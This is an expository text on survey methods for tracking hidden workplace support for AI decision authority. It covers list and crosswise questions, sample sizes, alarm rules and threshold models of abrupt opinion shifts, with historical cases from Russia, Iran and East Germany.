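Political acts can sometimes show whether people want a rule for everyone, which usage records can't. In *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026) surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in October and November 2024. The survey was about how AI and automation affect jobs, not about decision authority. Participants could choose one of three Change.org petitions: one to promote the technology, one to protect workers from it, and one that called for both. At the end of the survey, they got a link to the petition they had chosen.

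| | Share |
|---|---|
| Wanted politicians to intervene | 64% |
| Said they would sign a petition | 43% |
| Signed one | About 3% |

The first figure comes from the 3,304 people who hadn't read a political statement about AI beforehand, and the other two come from the whole sample. Only about one in 14 of those who said they would sign actually signed.

The other 13 may still have been sincere. Battiston and colleagues had wanted to show the link as soon as people said they would sign, but the polling company didn't allow it, so people had to stay interested until the last screen and then open another website to sign. Some may have been reluctant to give their names, although the researchers had added about 30 invented signatures to each petition in each country to reassure them. Others may have thought that a petition would achieve nothing.

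People who wanted politicians to intervene didn't necessarily oppose AI, because subsidies for innovation are also an intervention. The petition for protecting workers is a better measure of opposition. Among people who hadn't read a statement, 17% said they would sign it. About 1% of the whole sample actually did, accounting for 36% of all signatures.

The worker-protection petition accounted for 38% of the promised signatures and 36% of the real ones, while the pro-technology petition's share fell from 27% to 12%. If people had exaggerated their opposition more than their enthusiasm, the worker-protection petition should have lost more of its support than the others. The comparison is rough because most of the people in the full sample had read a political statement first, but it gives no reason to think the opposition was less sincere than the enthusiasm.

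The researchers could count clicks on the petition links by experimental group, but they couldn't match signatures to groups or to individual answers. A study of AI authority could count signatures by group if it gave each randomly assigned group its own copy of a petition, such as one for a law allowing only judges to refuse parole. Offering a petition for the opposite law on the same screen would make both positions equally easy to support. The signature counts would still understate support for both sides, but the difference between them would be more informative.

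## Tracking hidden support over time: sample sizes and alarm rules

One survey can suggest that a hospital has 9 points of hidden support, but it can't show whether the gap is growing. That requires repeating the survey unchanged.

### What has to stay the same

The U.S. Census Bureau regularly asks businesses whether they use AI. Until November 2025 it asked about use in "producing goods or services", and since then it has asked about use in any business function. The St. Louis Fed's *Measuring AI Adoption among Firms* reports that the measured share of businesses using AI was about 10% with the old question and 17% with the new one. Over the next six months the share stayed between 17% and 20%, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026). The new wording therefore changed the measured share at least twice as much as six months of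 real change did.

If a hospital has to reword its item or change how people answer it, it should give the old version to a random half of respondents in one wave and the new version to the other half. Lensvelt-Mulders, van der Heijden and colleagues (2006), in *A validation of a computer-assisted randomized response survey*, studied what happened when internet questionnaires replaced home interviews in Dutch research on benefit fraud.

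The harmless statements on a list should stay fixed too, although they can go out of date. If the hospital builds a large car park, few people will still want more parking. That lowers the counts on both lists equally, so the estimate remains unbiased, but more people will give an answer near zero, and the list will hide their individual views less well.

Every wave also needs a direct question for a separate random group and a control item that nobody has a reason to lie about, such as "The hospital should print its appointment letters in larger type." The hospital measures the control item both directly and with a list. The two results should agree, or at least differ by the same amount in every wave.

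### The control item in Russia

*Is Putin's popularity (still) real?*, by Frye, Gehlbach and colleagues, shows what can happen without a control item. They ran list experiments in Russia in 2015 and again from 2020 to 2022, with about 1,600 people per wave. Their control item was support for Fidel Castro, the former Cuban leader, which they thought Russians had no reason to hide. The table shows how many points lower the list estimate was than the direct one.

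| | Putin | Castro |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 5 to 9 | 9 |
| March 2021 | 19 to 23 | 22 |
| June 2022, lists of politicians | 21 | 14 |
| June 2022, lists of statements | 29 | 31 |

Judging by the first column alone, Russians were increasingly pretending to support Putin. But the gap for Castro grew too, so people were probably undercounting whatever was on the longer list. Frye and colleagues conclude that Putin was probably about as popular as the polls suggested, though they can't rule out some pretence.

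The researchers don't know why the undercounting grew. Between 2015 and 2020, the interviewers switched from paper to tablets, the polling company took over the random assignment, and one name on the Castro list changed.

A control item is as noisy as the item it checks. For June 2022, subtracting Castro's 14 points from Putin's 21 leaves 7 points of possible pretence, with a plausible range of roughly −6 to 20. Researchers can therefore use a control item to detect problems with a list, but they can't use it to correct the estimate precisely unless the sample is very large.

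### How many people each wave needs

Suppose the hospital's region wants to detect a rise in acceptance from 30% to 35% between two waves. It tests at the 5% level, so it has a 5% chance of reporting a change if nothing has changed. It also wants 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the rise if it is real.

Let V be the variance that each method has per respondent, so that the standard error of one wave with n people is √(V/n). Treating V as the same in both waves, the calculation has three steps:

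1. The standard error of the change between two independent waves is √(2V/n).
2. The test reports a change when the difference exceeds 1.96 standard errors. To exceed that 80% of the time, the true change must be another 0.84 standard errors larger, or 2.80 in total.
3. Setting the change d equal to 2.80 × √(2V/n) and solving for n gives n = 15.7 × V / d².

For a 5-point change, d² is 0.0025, so n = 6,280 × V. The methods differ only in V:

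- For a direct question, V = 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21, so n is about 1,300. (Allowing for the slightly higher variance at 35% makes it 1,370.)
- For a crosswise question whose unrelated trait applies to 25% of people, 60% say "same", so V = 0.6 × 0.4 / 0.5² = 0.96 and n is about 6,000.
- For a list experiment, the standard error in Newton's survey of students implies that counts had a variance of about 1.32. Half the sample sees each list, so V = 2 × 1.32 + 2 × 1.32 = 5.28, and n is about 33,000.

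A 15-point rise is three times as large, so it needs a ninth as many people:

| People needed per wave | 5-point rise | 15-point rise |
|---|---|---|
| Direct question | 1,300 | 150 |
| Crosswise question | 6,000 | 670 |
| List, counts varying as in the hospital example | 11,000 | 1,300 |
| List, counts varying as in Newton's survey | 33,000 | 3,700 |

The two list rows show how much the harmless statements matter. Two surveys of Newton's size, about 1,250 people each, would reliably detect only a change of 26 points or more.

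### A profession with 2,000 members

Now take a profession with only 2,000 reachable members, such as a country's dermatologists. The sample size is fixed, so the useful question is how large a rise must be before researchers have an 80% chance of detecting it:

| | All 2,000 answer | 1,000 answer |
|---|---|---|
| Direct question | 4 points | 6 points |
| Crosswise question | 9 points | 12 points |
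| List, as in the hospital example | 12 points | 17 points |
| List, as in Newton's survey | 20 points | 29 points |

Even if all 2,000 took part, a crosswise survey would detect a real 5-point rise only 37% of the time, and a list like Newton's about 10% of the time.

These figures treat the dermatologists as a sample from a larger population. If they are the whole profession and everyone answers, a direct question has no sampling error. The error in a list experiment barely falls, because respondents are still randomly assigned to lists.

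With so few people, the waves will mostly include the same individuals, so researchers may as well run a panel, following each person over time. The direct question then needs a much smaller sample because a person's answers tend to be similar from one wave to the next. In the Annenberg surveys, answers on AI's effect on the country correlated at 0.64 over four months. If yes-or-no answers about AI authority were as strongly correlated, about 500 people would be enough to detect a 5-point rise, instead of 1,300.

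In a crosswise panel, how much smaller the sample can be depends on whether researchers repeat the birthday question. If they ask a new one each wave, the noise is mostly new too, and they still need about 5,200 people. If they ask doctors about their mother's birthday every time, that date stays the same, so a doctor's answer changes only if their view of AI does. About 2,000 careful respondents would then be enough, which is just within reach for this profession.

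A doctor who switches from "same" to "different" reveals that she has changed her mind, and someone who guessed that she had come to accept AI decisions would be right at least three times in four. The researchers also have to link her answers over time, which may make her trust the survey less. In a list panel, people must keep the same list, because if a doctor's count rose from 2 to 3 when she moved from the short list to the long one, her view would be fairly obvious.

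### Changes in hidden support and in subgroups

Changes in hidden support are harder to detect than changes in private support, mainly because they tend to be smaller. If private acceptance at the hospital rises from 31% to 41% while professed acceptance rises from 22% to 28%, private acceptance has risen by 10 points but hidden support by only 4, from 9 to 13. The required sample size is inversely proportional to the square of the change, so detecting a change 2.5 times smaller takes 6.25 times as many people.

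The direct question also adds some chance error. A crosswise survey would need about 1,500 people per wave to detect the 10-point rise in private acceptance. Detecting the 4-point rise in hidden support would take about 11,000, and another 11,000 for the direct question. If professed acceptance had stayed at 22%, hidden support would have risen by 10 points, and about 1,800 people in each group would have been enough to detect the change.

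Studying subgroups multiplies the required sample size. Tracking a 5-point rise separately in five professions takes five crosswise samples of 6,000, or 30,000 people per wave. To show that acceptance rose by 5 points more among doctors than among clerks, researchers need 12,000 of each, because that comparison combines the errors of four estimates. A somewhat larger sample doesn't help much. Blair and colleagues calculate that increasing a list experiment's sample from 2,000 to 3,000 people lowers the smallest difference between groups it can reliably detect from 20 points to 18.

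Testing several groups also produces more false positives. With five independent groups in which nothing has changed, the chance that at least one shows a significant change is 1 − 0.95⁵, or 23%.

### Getting more from each wave

A double list halves the variance, which would reduce the 33,000 people in the Newton example to about 17,000. Blair and colleagues put the reduction from combining a list with a direct question at 12% to 50%. If this could reduce the double-list sample by a further 30%, about 12,000 people would be enough. They also report an 88% reduction in a study that used known vote totals, but there is no official count of private attitudes to AI authority.

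A joint estimate can also show a false trend, because it counts everyone who says yes when asked directly as accepting AI decision authority. Suppose nobody changes their mind and private acceptance stays at 31%, but the hospital's managers start praising AI, and 10% of staff now profess an acceptance they don't hold. Professed acceptance rises from 22% to 32%. The joint estimate adds the 9% who still hide their acceptance, so it rises from 31% to 41%.

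Aronow and colleagues propose a test of people who say yes when asked directly, and it can reveal this. If all of these people really agreed, their average count would be 1 higher on the long list than on the short one. Here it would be only 0.69 higher, because 10 of every 32 don't really agree. Researchers should run this test in every wave and also report the list estimate on its own.

Pooling waves is simpler. Four quarterly surveys of 8,300 people add up to about 33,000 a year, enough to compare one year with the next. But pooling is slower to show a change, because if acceptance jumps by 5 points in the middle of a year, that year's average rises by only 2.5 points.

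Researchers can also fit a straight line through all the waves instead of comparing two at a time. With 1,000 crosswise answers every quarter for five years, comparing the first and last waves gives a standard error of 4.4 points for the total rise. Fitting a line through all 20 waves reduces the standard error to 2.3 points, if the rise is steady.

#### The Dutch benefit surveys

The Dutch government monitored disability benefits with repeated randomized response surveys. *Repeated Cross-Sectional Randomized Response Data* (Frank, van den Hout and van der Heijden) analyses three waves in which recipients answered whether they ever felt able to work more hours without reporting it.

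| | 2000 | 2002 | 2004 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Respondents | 1,308 | 1,760 | 830 |
| Estimated share breaking the rule | 16% | 10% | 7% |
| Estimated share evading the question | 13% | 15% | 11% |
| Share breaking the rule, corrected for evasion | 24% | 17% | 11% |

The researchers tested for a trend across all three waves and found a clear decline. Evasion, which here means saying no when the chance device requires a yes, can't explain the decline because it was about equally common in each wave. The estimates of evasion come from three other health questions in the same surveys, where some people seemed to say no to everything.

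The survey had also switched from playing cards to dice after 2000. Frank and colleagues used each device's own odds for its wave, which puts all the estimates on the same scale only if those odds are right. In the dice version, people had to say yes if they threw 2, 3 or 4, say no if they threw 11 or 12, and otherwise tell the truth. With those odds, the published counts give 13% for 2002 and 9% for 2004, rather than the reported 10% and 7%. The researchers presumably used slightly different odds. The decline remains, but a small difference in the assumed odds moved the estimates by 2 or 3 points, which would matter a great deal in a survey meant to detect a 5-point change.

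### How often a survey raises a false alarm

Suppose the hospital runs a crosswise survey every quarter for five years and compares each of the 20 results with a benchmark from a much larger earlier survey, testing at the 5% level. If private acceptance never changes, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%, and the hospital should expect one on average. If it reacts only to rises, the chance of at least one falls to 1 − 0.975²⁰, or 40%.

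The hospital could run each test at the 0.25% level instead of 5%, which would keep the chance of any false alarm over the five years to about 5%. A result would then have to be about 3 standard errors from the benchmark to raise an alarm, and keeping 80% power would take nearly twice as many people.

It could instead wait until a new sample in the next quarter also shows a significant rise. The chance of two false rises in a row at some point in the five years is about 1%. But the warning comes three months later, and if each survey has an 80% chance of detecting the rise, both will detect it only 64% of the time.

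All of this assumes that the first survey, which serves as the benchmark, is accurate. If it happened to be 4 points too low, every later survey would tend to show a rise even if support hadn't changed, and repeating the survey wouldn't expose the mistake.

### An alarm rule that uses two methods

Repeating the same method also repeats its biases. A better rule requires a rise in two measures that tend to go wrong in different ways. For example, the hospital could raise an alarm only if all three of these conditions hold:

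- The crosswise estimate is more than 1.96 standard errors above its benchmark.
- The estimate from a list with a placebo item, answered by different people, is more than one standard error above its own benchmark.
- The gap between the list and direct results for the control item hasn't changed significantly.

If true acceptance is 30% and respondents become more careless, the crosswise estimate rises toward 50% while the list estimate falls toward zero. Because the two estimates move in opposite directions, the hospital raises no alarm.

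By chance alone, the first condition holds in 2.5% of quarters and the second in 16%. If the errors are independent, both hold in 0.4% of quarters. The chance of a false alarm over five years is then about 8%, compared with 40% for the crosswise survey alone. The third condition can only lower that chance.

If 2,000 people answered by each method every quarter, and the list were as precise as the hospital's, the first two conditions would both hold in just under half of the quarters after a real 5-point rise and in nearly all quarters after a 15-point rise. Quarterly monitoring on this scale is therefore suited to finding large shifts, and the absence of an alarm doesn't show that nothing has changed.

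The two methods still use the same item and possibly the same recruitment, so anything that affects the item or the recruitment can move both estimates. A third measure based on behaviour would help, such as the share of doctors who choose each month to let the software set their patients' dates. That share can also rise because the software has become more convenient, so it should support an alarm rather than trigger one.

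### What can look like a trend

#### New products

The meaning of an item about "an AI system" can change over time even if its wording stays the same. Staff may think of clumsy scheduling software in one wave and, two years later, of an assistant they use every day. The direct, crosswise and list estimates could then all rise while the control item stays flat, the same pattern that would appear if people had become more willing to hand over authority.

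The hospital can separate the two by giving a random group a version of the question that describes the system's abilities, for example that it makes a scheduling mistake in one case out of 100. If acceptance rises for the general version but not for the specific one, people are probably thinking of a better product. The hospital could also ask a few respondents afterwards which system they had in mind.

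#### A changing panel

Suppose 20% of doctors and 45% of clerks accept AI decisions. If doctors make up 60% of respondents in the first wave and 40% in the second, and the rest are clerks, measured acceptance rises from 30% to 35% without anyone changing their mind. Researchers can see this by comparing respondents' professions across the waves, and can remove the false rise by weighting both waves to the same mix of professions. A false rise is harder to spot when it happens because people who dislike AI stop answering surveys about it. Returning panel members would then look more favourable than new recruits from the same professions.

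#### More careless answers

If the share of people answering a crosswise question at random grows from 10% to 30%, support for a view that 5% of people hold appears to rise by 9 points. An anchor question would expose the problem because its estimate would rise from 5% to 15%. Language models that fill in surveys may answer the anchor correctly, so comparing online results with in-person ones is a better way to detect them.

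#### Publicity about the survey

If a local newspaper reports that staff secretly favour AI, supporters may become more open, and opponents may answer strategically to correct the impression. A jump in the survey results right after the report, mainly among people who had heard of it, would suggest that the publicity caused it. But people who follow such news may differ in other ways, so the hospital could learn more by releasing its results to a random half of its departments first and surveying everyone before the other half sees them.

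Publicity can also frighten people, for instance if it suggests that managers could trace the answers. Sayed, Cruyff and van der Heijden note in *Modeling Evasive Response Bias in Randomized Response* that randomized response removes evasive answers only partly. One of the two models they compare estimates evasion using two random groups given different odds.

At the hospital, one group could be told to say yes if they roll a 1, and the other if they roll a 1, 2 or 3. Anyone who rolls another number is asked to answer truthfully. Honest supporters always say yes, honest opponents say yes only when the die requires it, and evaders always say no. Suppose 35% of the first group and 55% of the second say yes. The 20-point difference comes from honest opponents, whose chance of having to say yes rises from one sixth to one half, an increase of one third. They must therefore make up 20% / (1/3),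 or 60% of staff. Honest supporters are 35% − 60%/6, or 25%, and the remaining 15% are evaders, whose views are unknown. If the share of evaders grows after a newspaper story while the estimate of honest supporters falls, the fall probably reflects fear rather than a change of opinion.

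## Whether a measured gap can warn of an abrupt public shift

A hospital that detects a real rise in private acceptance of AI decisions doesn't know whether anyone will express it in a meeting. To forecast that, it needs to know each person's threshold, which is the share of others who must openly take a position before that person will. It also needs to know whom each person watches and what event might get the first few to speak.

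### One hundred officials

Granovetter (1978), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, imagined 100 people in a square where a riot might start. One person will riot even if nobody else does, so his threshold is 0. Another will join once one person is rioting, another once two are, and so on up to someone who joins only after 99 others. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window, which brings in the person with threshold 1. Those two bring in the person with threshold 2, and eventually all 100 riot.

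If someone with threshold 2 replaces the person with threshold 1, the window still breaks, but nobody is willing to be the second rioter, so only one person riots.

The same arithmetic applies to 100 officials in a ministry who all privately accept AI decisions on routine permits, subject to appeal, but have never said so:

| | Thresholds 0, 1, 2, 3 … 99 | Thresholds 0, 2, 2, 3 … 99 |
|---|---|---|
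| Privately accept AI decisions | 100% | 100% |
| Openly accept them at the start | 0% | 0% |
| Hidden support | +100 points | +100 points |
| Average threshold | 49.50 | 49.51 |
| Openly accept them in the end | 100% | 1% |

A perfect survey of private attitudes would give the same result in both ministries. Even asking officials for their thresholds in bands of ten wouldn't help much, because both ministries have ten people between 0 and 9, ten between 10 and 19, and so on.

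A trivial event could tip the ministry that is stuck at 1%. If the minister praises the permit software in a speech, one of the two officials with threshold 2 may become willing to speak second, and then all 100 will speak.

Granovetter's calculation works for any set of thresholds. If F(r) is the share of people whose threshold is r or lower, then

share who act next = F(share who act now)

and the process stops when the two shares are equal. He tried it with 100 people whose thresholds followed a bell curve with an average of 25. When the thresholds were close together, at most about six people acted. Once their standard deviation passed about 12.2, the number jumped to nearly 100, although the average threshold hadn't changed.

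Chance also matters when groups form. Suppose thresholds are evenly spread in a large population, and groups of 100 form at random. Granovetter calculated that 37% of these groups would have nobody with threshold 0, and another 14% would have one such person but nobody with threshold 1. So in about half the groups, at most one person would act. Ten hospitals that recruit from the same population could end up with very different levels of open support for AI, even if their staff had the same private views on average.

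### Whom people watch

The example assumes that everyone can see everyone else and gives them equal weight. Granovetter also considered people who give their friends double weight. Take an official with a threshold of 50% in a ministry where 48 of 100 people have spoken up. With equal weights, she would stay quiet. But if 20 of the 100 are her friends and 15 of those have spoken up, counting friends twice turns 48 out of 100 into 63 out of 120, or 52.5%, and she speaks up.

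Friendships can also stop a cascade. Granovetter simulated the crowd with thresholds from 0 to 99, and for most of the friendship patterns he tried, the most common outcome was a single rioter. The crowd with nobody at threshold 1 rarely got past five or ten rioters.

A hospital could ask staff whose opinions on software they take seriously and use the answers to map who influences whom. But the map would have to name people, and to use it in a forecast, researchers would have to link each name to that person's private attitude. A doctor who agreed to give her view because nobody could trace it to her may not agree to that.

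### Kuran's case against prediction

Private attitudes influence thresholds, as the economist Timur Kuran modelled in *Sparks and prairie fires* (1989). He treats taking a public position as a trade-off between reputation and integrity. In his model, people gain more social rewards from backing a side the more supporters it already has. Misrepresenting their views causes them psychological discomfort, which grows with the distance between the private view and the stated one.

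Here is a simplified version for the ministry. Let x be an official's private view, from 0 (a human must decide) to 1 (AI should decide), and let c be how much it bothers her to misrepresent it. If the rewards rise evenly with each side's share of supporters, she will openly back AI decisions once the share who already do reaches

threshold = ½ + c × (½ − x)

An official with x = 0.9 and c = 1 has a threshold of 10%. A colleague with the same view but c = 0.25 has a threshold of 40%, and so does someone with a much milder view (x = 0.6) and c = 1. A list experiment or a crosswise question measures at best how many people are on each side of the issue, but it doesn't measure c.

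Kuran used the model to explain why some revolutions surprised nearly everyone. People who dislike a government hide it while the opposition looks weak, so the government looks secure. A slight surge in visible opposition can bring out people with low thresholds, who bring out others. A CIA study in September 1977 found the Shah of Iran's position very secure, 16 months before his monarchy fell. Ayatollah Khomeini, leading the revolution from exile, privately told associates in the spring of 1978 that the Shah would survive it. Lenin told a Swiss audience in early 1917 that older men like himself wouldn't live to see Russia's great explosion, which came within weeks.

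The same revolutions look inevitable afterwards because, once people stop hiding their grievances, historians can find plenty of causes that nobody could easily have observed before. Kuran's paper *Now out of Never* (1991) applies this argument to the collapse of communism in Eastern Europe in 1989. It argues that by hiding their dislike of their governments, people misled everyone, including themselves, about the chances of a successful uprising. Kuran later published an article called *The Inevitability of Future Revolutionary Surprises* (1995).

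These cases are good evidence that well-informed people can fail to foresee a revolution, but weaker evidence that hidden discontent leads to one, because Kuran chose revolutions that happened and came as a surprise. To judge how often hidden discontent ends in revolution, we would also need to look at countries where people hid their discontent for decades and no revolution followed. Kuran himself says that big social changes aren't always sudden and that people sometimes anticipate them.

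*Can Understanding Undermine Explanation?*, the sociologist Charles Kurzman's paper on the Iranian revolution, also raises a problem for threshold models. Kurzman argues that people acted largely on guesses about what others would do, and that these guesses could change quickly and unpredictably. If so, an official's threshold of 40% on Monday is a poor guide to that official's threshold on Friday. A forecaster needs thresholds to stay the same from the survey until the event, whereas Granovetter's model requires this only while the process runs.

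### The secret youth surveys in Leipzig

East Germany had better data on private discontent than Kuran's argument might suggest. The Central Institute for Youth Research in Leipzig had surveyed young people since 1966. According to German History in Documents and Images, an online collection of historical sources, it could do so under Erich Honecker only if it treated the surveys as classified information for the state and party leadership. Its director, Walter Friedrich, published many of the results after the regime fell. Friedrich (1990), in *Aus Politik und Zeitgeschichte*, gives the percentages who felt strongly or very strongly attached to East Germany:

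| | Apprentices | Young workers | Students |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1985 | 51 | 57 | 70 |
| 1986 | 48 | 46 | 68 |
| May 1988 | 28 | 32 | 52 |
| October 1988 | 18 | 19 | – |
| February 1989 | – | – | 34 |

Other answers changed in the same direction. The share of apprentices who fully agreed that socialism would prevail throughout the world fell from 50% in 1984 to 10% in May 1988. Among young members of the ruling party, the share who strongly identified with it fell from 81% in 1986 to 48% in the spring of 1989.

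The institute surveyed 440 apprentices in May 1988 and 830 in October. If these had been random samples, the 10-point fall between them would be about four standard errors. They weren't random, and people filled in the questionnaires in groups, so the real uncertainty is larger. The 1985 apprentices were all male, which makes 1986 a safer starting point. But a fall from 48% to 18% in about two years, with similar falls among workers and students, is hard to explain as an accident of sampling. A change in the question's wording can't explain it either, because the institute made that change between 1979 and 1983, before the fall began.

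These were direct questions on anonymous written questionnaires. Young people were willing to tell the researchers that they no longer felt attached to the country, and censorship kept everyone else from finding out. Some may still have exaggerated their loyalty, in which case true attachment was even lower. Direct questions were enough to detect the decline, without randomized response or list experiments.

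#### What the surveys could have foretold

Anyone who saw the figures in late 1988 could have concluded that the government was rapidly losing young people's support, and Friedrich did. A year before the Berlin Wall opened, he wrote *Some Reflections on Mental and Cultural Processes in the GDR* (1988), a memo to Egon Krenz, a member of the party leadership. It described young people's growing alienation and recommended giving citizens more freedom.

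The surveys couldn't have shown when a revolt would come, or even that one was likely. Between 1975 and 1979, the share of apprentices who were proud to be East German citizens fell from 57% to 40%, and no revolt followed at the time. A rule that treated falling attachment as a warning would have predicted a revolt ten years too early.

They also couldn't have shown how the government would respond. Leipzig may have come close to bloodshed on October 9, 1989, according to a New York Review of Books discussion of Mary Elise Sarotte's book *1989*. The authorities mobilised 8,000 police, soldiers and secret police, and told hospitals to prepare beds. Shooting might have raised most people's thresholds and ended the protests, or it might have enraged people and lowered their thresholds.

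Opp, a German sociologist, concludes from surveys conducted in 1990 that East German protesters had overestimated their chances of success. This isn't certain, because people who recall their expectations after winning may exaggerate them. But if he is right, even a forecaster with good data on private attitudes and thresholds would also have had to predict that people would be too optimistic.

Attitudes also did not move steadily in one direction once the change began. In November 1989, 72% of pupils surveyed felt fully like East German citizens, but only 44% did in February 1990. Friedrich attributes the high figure to hopes for a reformed East Germany, which had faded by February as unification became likely. A forecast based on the November survey would have predicted the opposite of what happened.

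#### Testing a gap as a warning

A single country can't show how often a warning like this is right. For AI, researchers could measure hidden support in many organisations and see which ones later change. Suppose they follow 100 hospitals for a year, and count an abrupt shift whenever open acceptance of AI decisions rises by at least 20 points within a month:

| | Abrupt shift | No abrupt shift |
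|---|---|---|
| Large hidden support at the start | 4 | 16 |
| Little or none | 2 | 78 |

In this invented example, a shift is eight times as likely in a hospital with large hidden support (20%, compared with 2.5%). The gap would help predict a shift, but four out of five warnings would be false alarms. The researchers should keep their forecasts sealed until the year is over so that they can't influence the result.

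### Measuring thresholds

Threshold models can predict well when researchers control the incentives. Andreoni, Nikiforakis and Siegenthaler tested one in *Predicting social tipping and norm change in controlled experiments*, a 2021 laboratory study. They gradually changed participants' payoffs so that a shared habit became harmful to the group. Participants lost money if they gave up the habit before the others did. The model correctly predicted whether a group would abandon the habit in 96% of cases.

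In an experiment on norm change, many groups kept a harmful norm even when participants could set the penalty for being different themselves, because they set it too high. Most groups abandoned the norm when the researchers helped everyone understand the benefits of changing. The first people to abandon it tended to be more willing to take risks and to dislike conformity more.

The 96% figure shows that thresholds can explain when a group changes, but not that a hospital could predict its own staff equally well. The researchers knew what each choice was worth because they were paying for it, whereas a hospital would have to estimate what a doctor loses when colleagues think less of her.

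#### Asking people directly

A survey could ask: "Would you say openly that an AI system should set appointment dates if 40% of your colleagues did?" To avoid suggesting a pattern of answers, researchers could split 1,000 staff into five random groups of 200 and give each group a different percentage. Suppose they get these results:

| Colleagues who already say so | Staff who would say so too |
|---|---|
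| 0% | 5% |
| 20% | 18% |
| 40% | 45% |
| 60% | 65% |
| 80% | 70% |

These answers estimate F, so Granovetter's calculation applies. If we join the points with straight lines and start with nobody speaking, open support stops rising at about 14%, because only 14% would speak if 14% already did. But if the answer in the second row were 22% instead of 18%, open support would pass 20% and continue to about 67%. With 200 people in the group, the standard error of that answer is about 3 points, so we couldn't tell from the survey whether open support would stop near 14% or rise to about 67%.

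The answers may also be wrong. A doctor who hides her acceptance of AI decisions has a reason to say no at every percentage, because a yes would reveal it. A crosswise question would protect her, but it would raise the standard error to about 7 points. People may also not know what they would do. Granovetter warns that thresholds are hard to measure with confidence before people act, and that someone with a threshold of 17% may not be able to tell 15% from 20%.

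The question also leaves out which colleagues have spoken. A nurse might wait for 40% of the staff to speak, but speak at once if the head physician does. Some people may also fall silent again as support grows. Granovetter gives the example of someone who joins a riot when half the crowd has, but leaves at 90% because a riot that large could bring reprisals. A doctor might likewise defend AI decisions while doing so seems bold, then stop when managers start talking about cutting jobs.

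#### Learning from the order in which people act

Behaviour in places that have already changed is better evidence. If someone was the 18th of 100 people to act, her threshold was probably about 17%. Researchers can then look for traits that go with low thresholds and use them to predict what will happen elsewhere.

Granovetter describes a test by Dozier (1977) that used records of the month each woman in 23 Korean villages first used family planning. Dozier estimated how women's thresholds related to their characteristics in 18 villages, then predicted adoption in the other five. The model predicted worse than ordinary statistical methods when the characteristics explained less than half of the variation in thresholds, but far better when they explained more than half, with many predictions almost exactly right.

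That result is less impressive than it sounds, because Dozier couldn't have measured some of the characteristics beforehand. A hospital group could run a fairer test by recording the order in which doctors at its first few clinics let software set dates, then making predictions for the remaining clinics before they get the software. The threshold for using software may differ from the threshold for openly supporting it.

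### A fast change in plain sight

Opinion can also change quickly when few people are hiding their views. In Gallup's polls, the share of Americans who thought the law should recognise same-sex marriages rose from 27% in 1996 to 60% in 2015, an average of about 1.7 points a year. Two ordinary polls of 1,000 people, four years apart, would usually detect a rise at that pace.

Some critics suspected that people were exaggerating their support for same-sex marriage to seem tolerant. Lax, Phillips and Stollwerk tested this in *Are Survey Respondents Lying about Their Support for Same-Sex Marriage?* (2016). They ran a list experiment in a large 2013 national survey and found no evidence that concealment distorted the overall result. They also found none in a second list experiment, on whether laws against job discrimination should cover sexual orientation.

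Some people may still have hidden or feigned support, since the two can cancel out in these results. An experiment in 2013 can't show what people concealed in 1996, when supporters had more reason to keep quiet. But the rise was mainly hidden support coming into the open only if concealment accounts for most of the 33 points, and there is no good evidence that it does. Many people apparently changed their minds, and younger generations with different views replaced older ones.

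If attitudes to AI authority change in this way, a direct question repeated every few months will detect the change earlier and more cheaply than one that conceals individual answers. Hidden support would stay near zero throughout, so a hospital that tracked only the gap would miss the change.

### Secret ballots

A secret ballot can produce an abrupt public shift without thresholds, because each voter can act on a private attitude without waiting for others to speak, and the result becomes public all at once. In an interview with Persuasion, an online magazine, Kuran lists two such votes, the Brexit referendum and Trump's election, among the surprises that few or no people saw coming.

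A measured gap should be most useful before a secret ballot. If a hospital's staff were about to vote secretly on whether software should set appointment dates, a good estimate of private acceptance would directly forecast the result, apart from differences in who votes. In Mississippi's vote on the anti-abortion amendment, many voters concealed their opposition from pollsters but voted against the measure. Kuran defines a private preference as the position a person would take in a secret ballot.

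### When publishing the gap changes it

A published estimate of hidden support can affect the behaviour it is supposed to predict, just as learning other men's views changed what men did in the Saudi experiment.

If a hospital's staff saw the estimate of their colleagues' private views, the number who would speak up would depend on why they had stayed quiet. Those who feared being alone in their opinion would learn that they weren't, but those waiting for colleagues to take the first risk might keep waiting, because they would know only that their colleagues had answered a survey privately.

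Gavrilets, Karl and Gelfand (2026), in *The cultural evolution of pluralistic ignorance*, offer a model that separates these two obstacles. Leaving out any material benefit, a person speaks in favour of a new norm when

k₁ × own attitude + k₂ × perceived attitude of others > cost of speaking

Attitudes run from −1 (against) to 1 (in favour), and k₁ and k₂ are the weights a person gives to her own view and to the views she thinks others hold. Suppose both weights are 1. A doctor's own attitude is 0.5, she thinks the average colleague is at −0.4, and the penalty for speaking is 0.3. The left side is 0.1, so she stays silent. If a published survey raises her estimate of her colleagues to −0.1, the left side becomes 0.4 and she speaks. Even with her original estimate, she would speak if the hospital reduced the penalty to 0.05 by protecting staff from reprisals.

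Gavrilets and colleagues conclude that accurate information works best in cultures with flexible norms, while reducing the penalties for speaking works better where norms are strict. They assumed how strictness changes the weights rather than measuring it, so their conclusion is a hypothesis to test.

Publishing an estimate of the gap can also prevent the shift it warns of. A union that learns of growing private support for AI decisions may campaign against them, or managers who learn of clerks' private objections may overcome them by promising that no clerk will lose a job. If the expected shift then doesn't happen, that doesn't prove the estimate was wrong.

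### Change without a change of opinion

Employers and lawmakers can change public behaviour overnight without persuading anyone. If the hospital's directors order every department to let the software set routine dates from January 1, use will jump to nearly 100% even if private acceptance stays at 31%. An attitude survey would give no warning of the jump, but the directors' budget, a contract with a software company or a draft law might. A court or regulator could end the practice just as suddenly.

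Competition can have a similar effect without an order. Granovetter describes David Matza's interviews with delinquent boys, most of whom didn't think it right to break the law or particularly want to. They joined in because they would have lost status by refusing once others had started. Heads of department could hand decisions to AI in the same way, each afraid of seeming old-fashioned after the others had done it. This would produce an abrupt public shift toward AI authority with no hidden support behind it. If private acceptance were no higher afterwards, only what people say and do would have changed.
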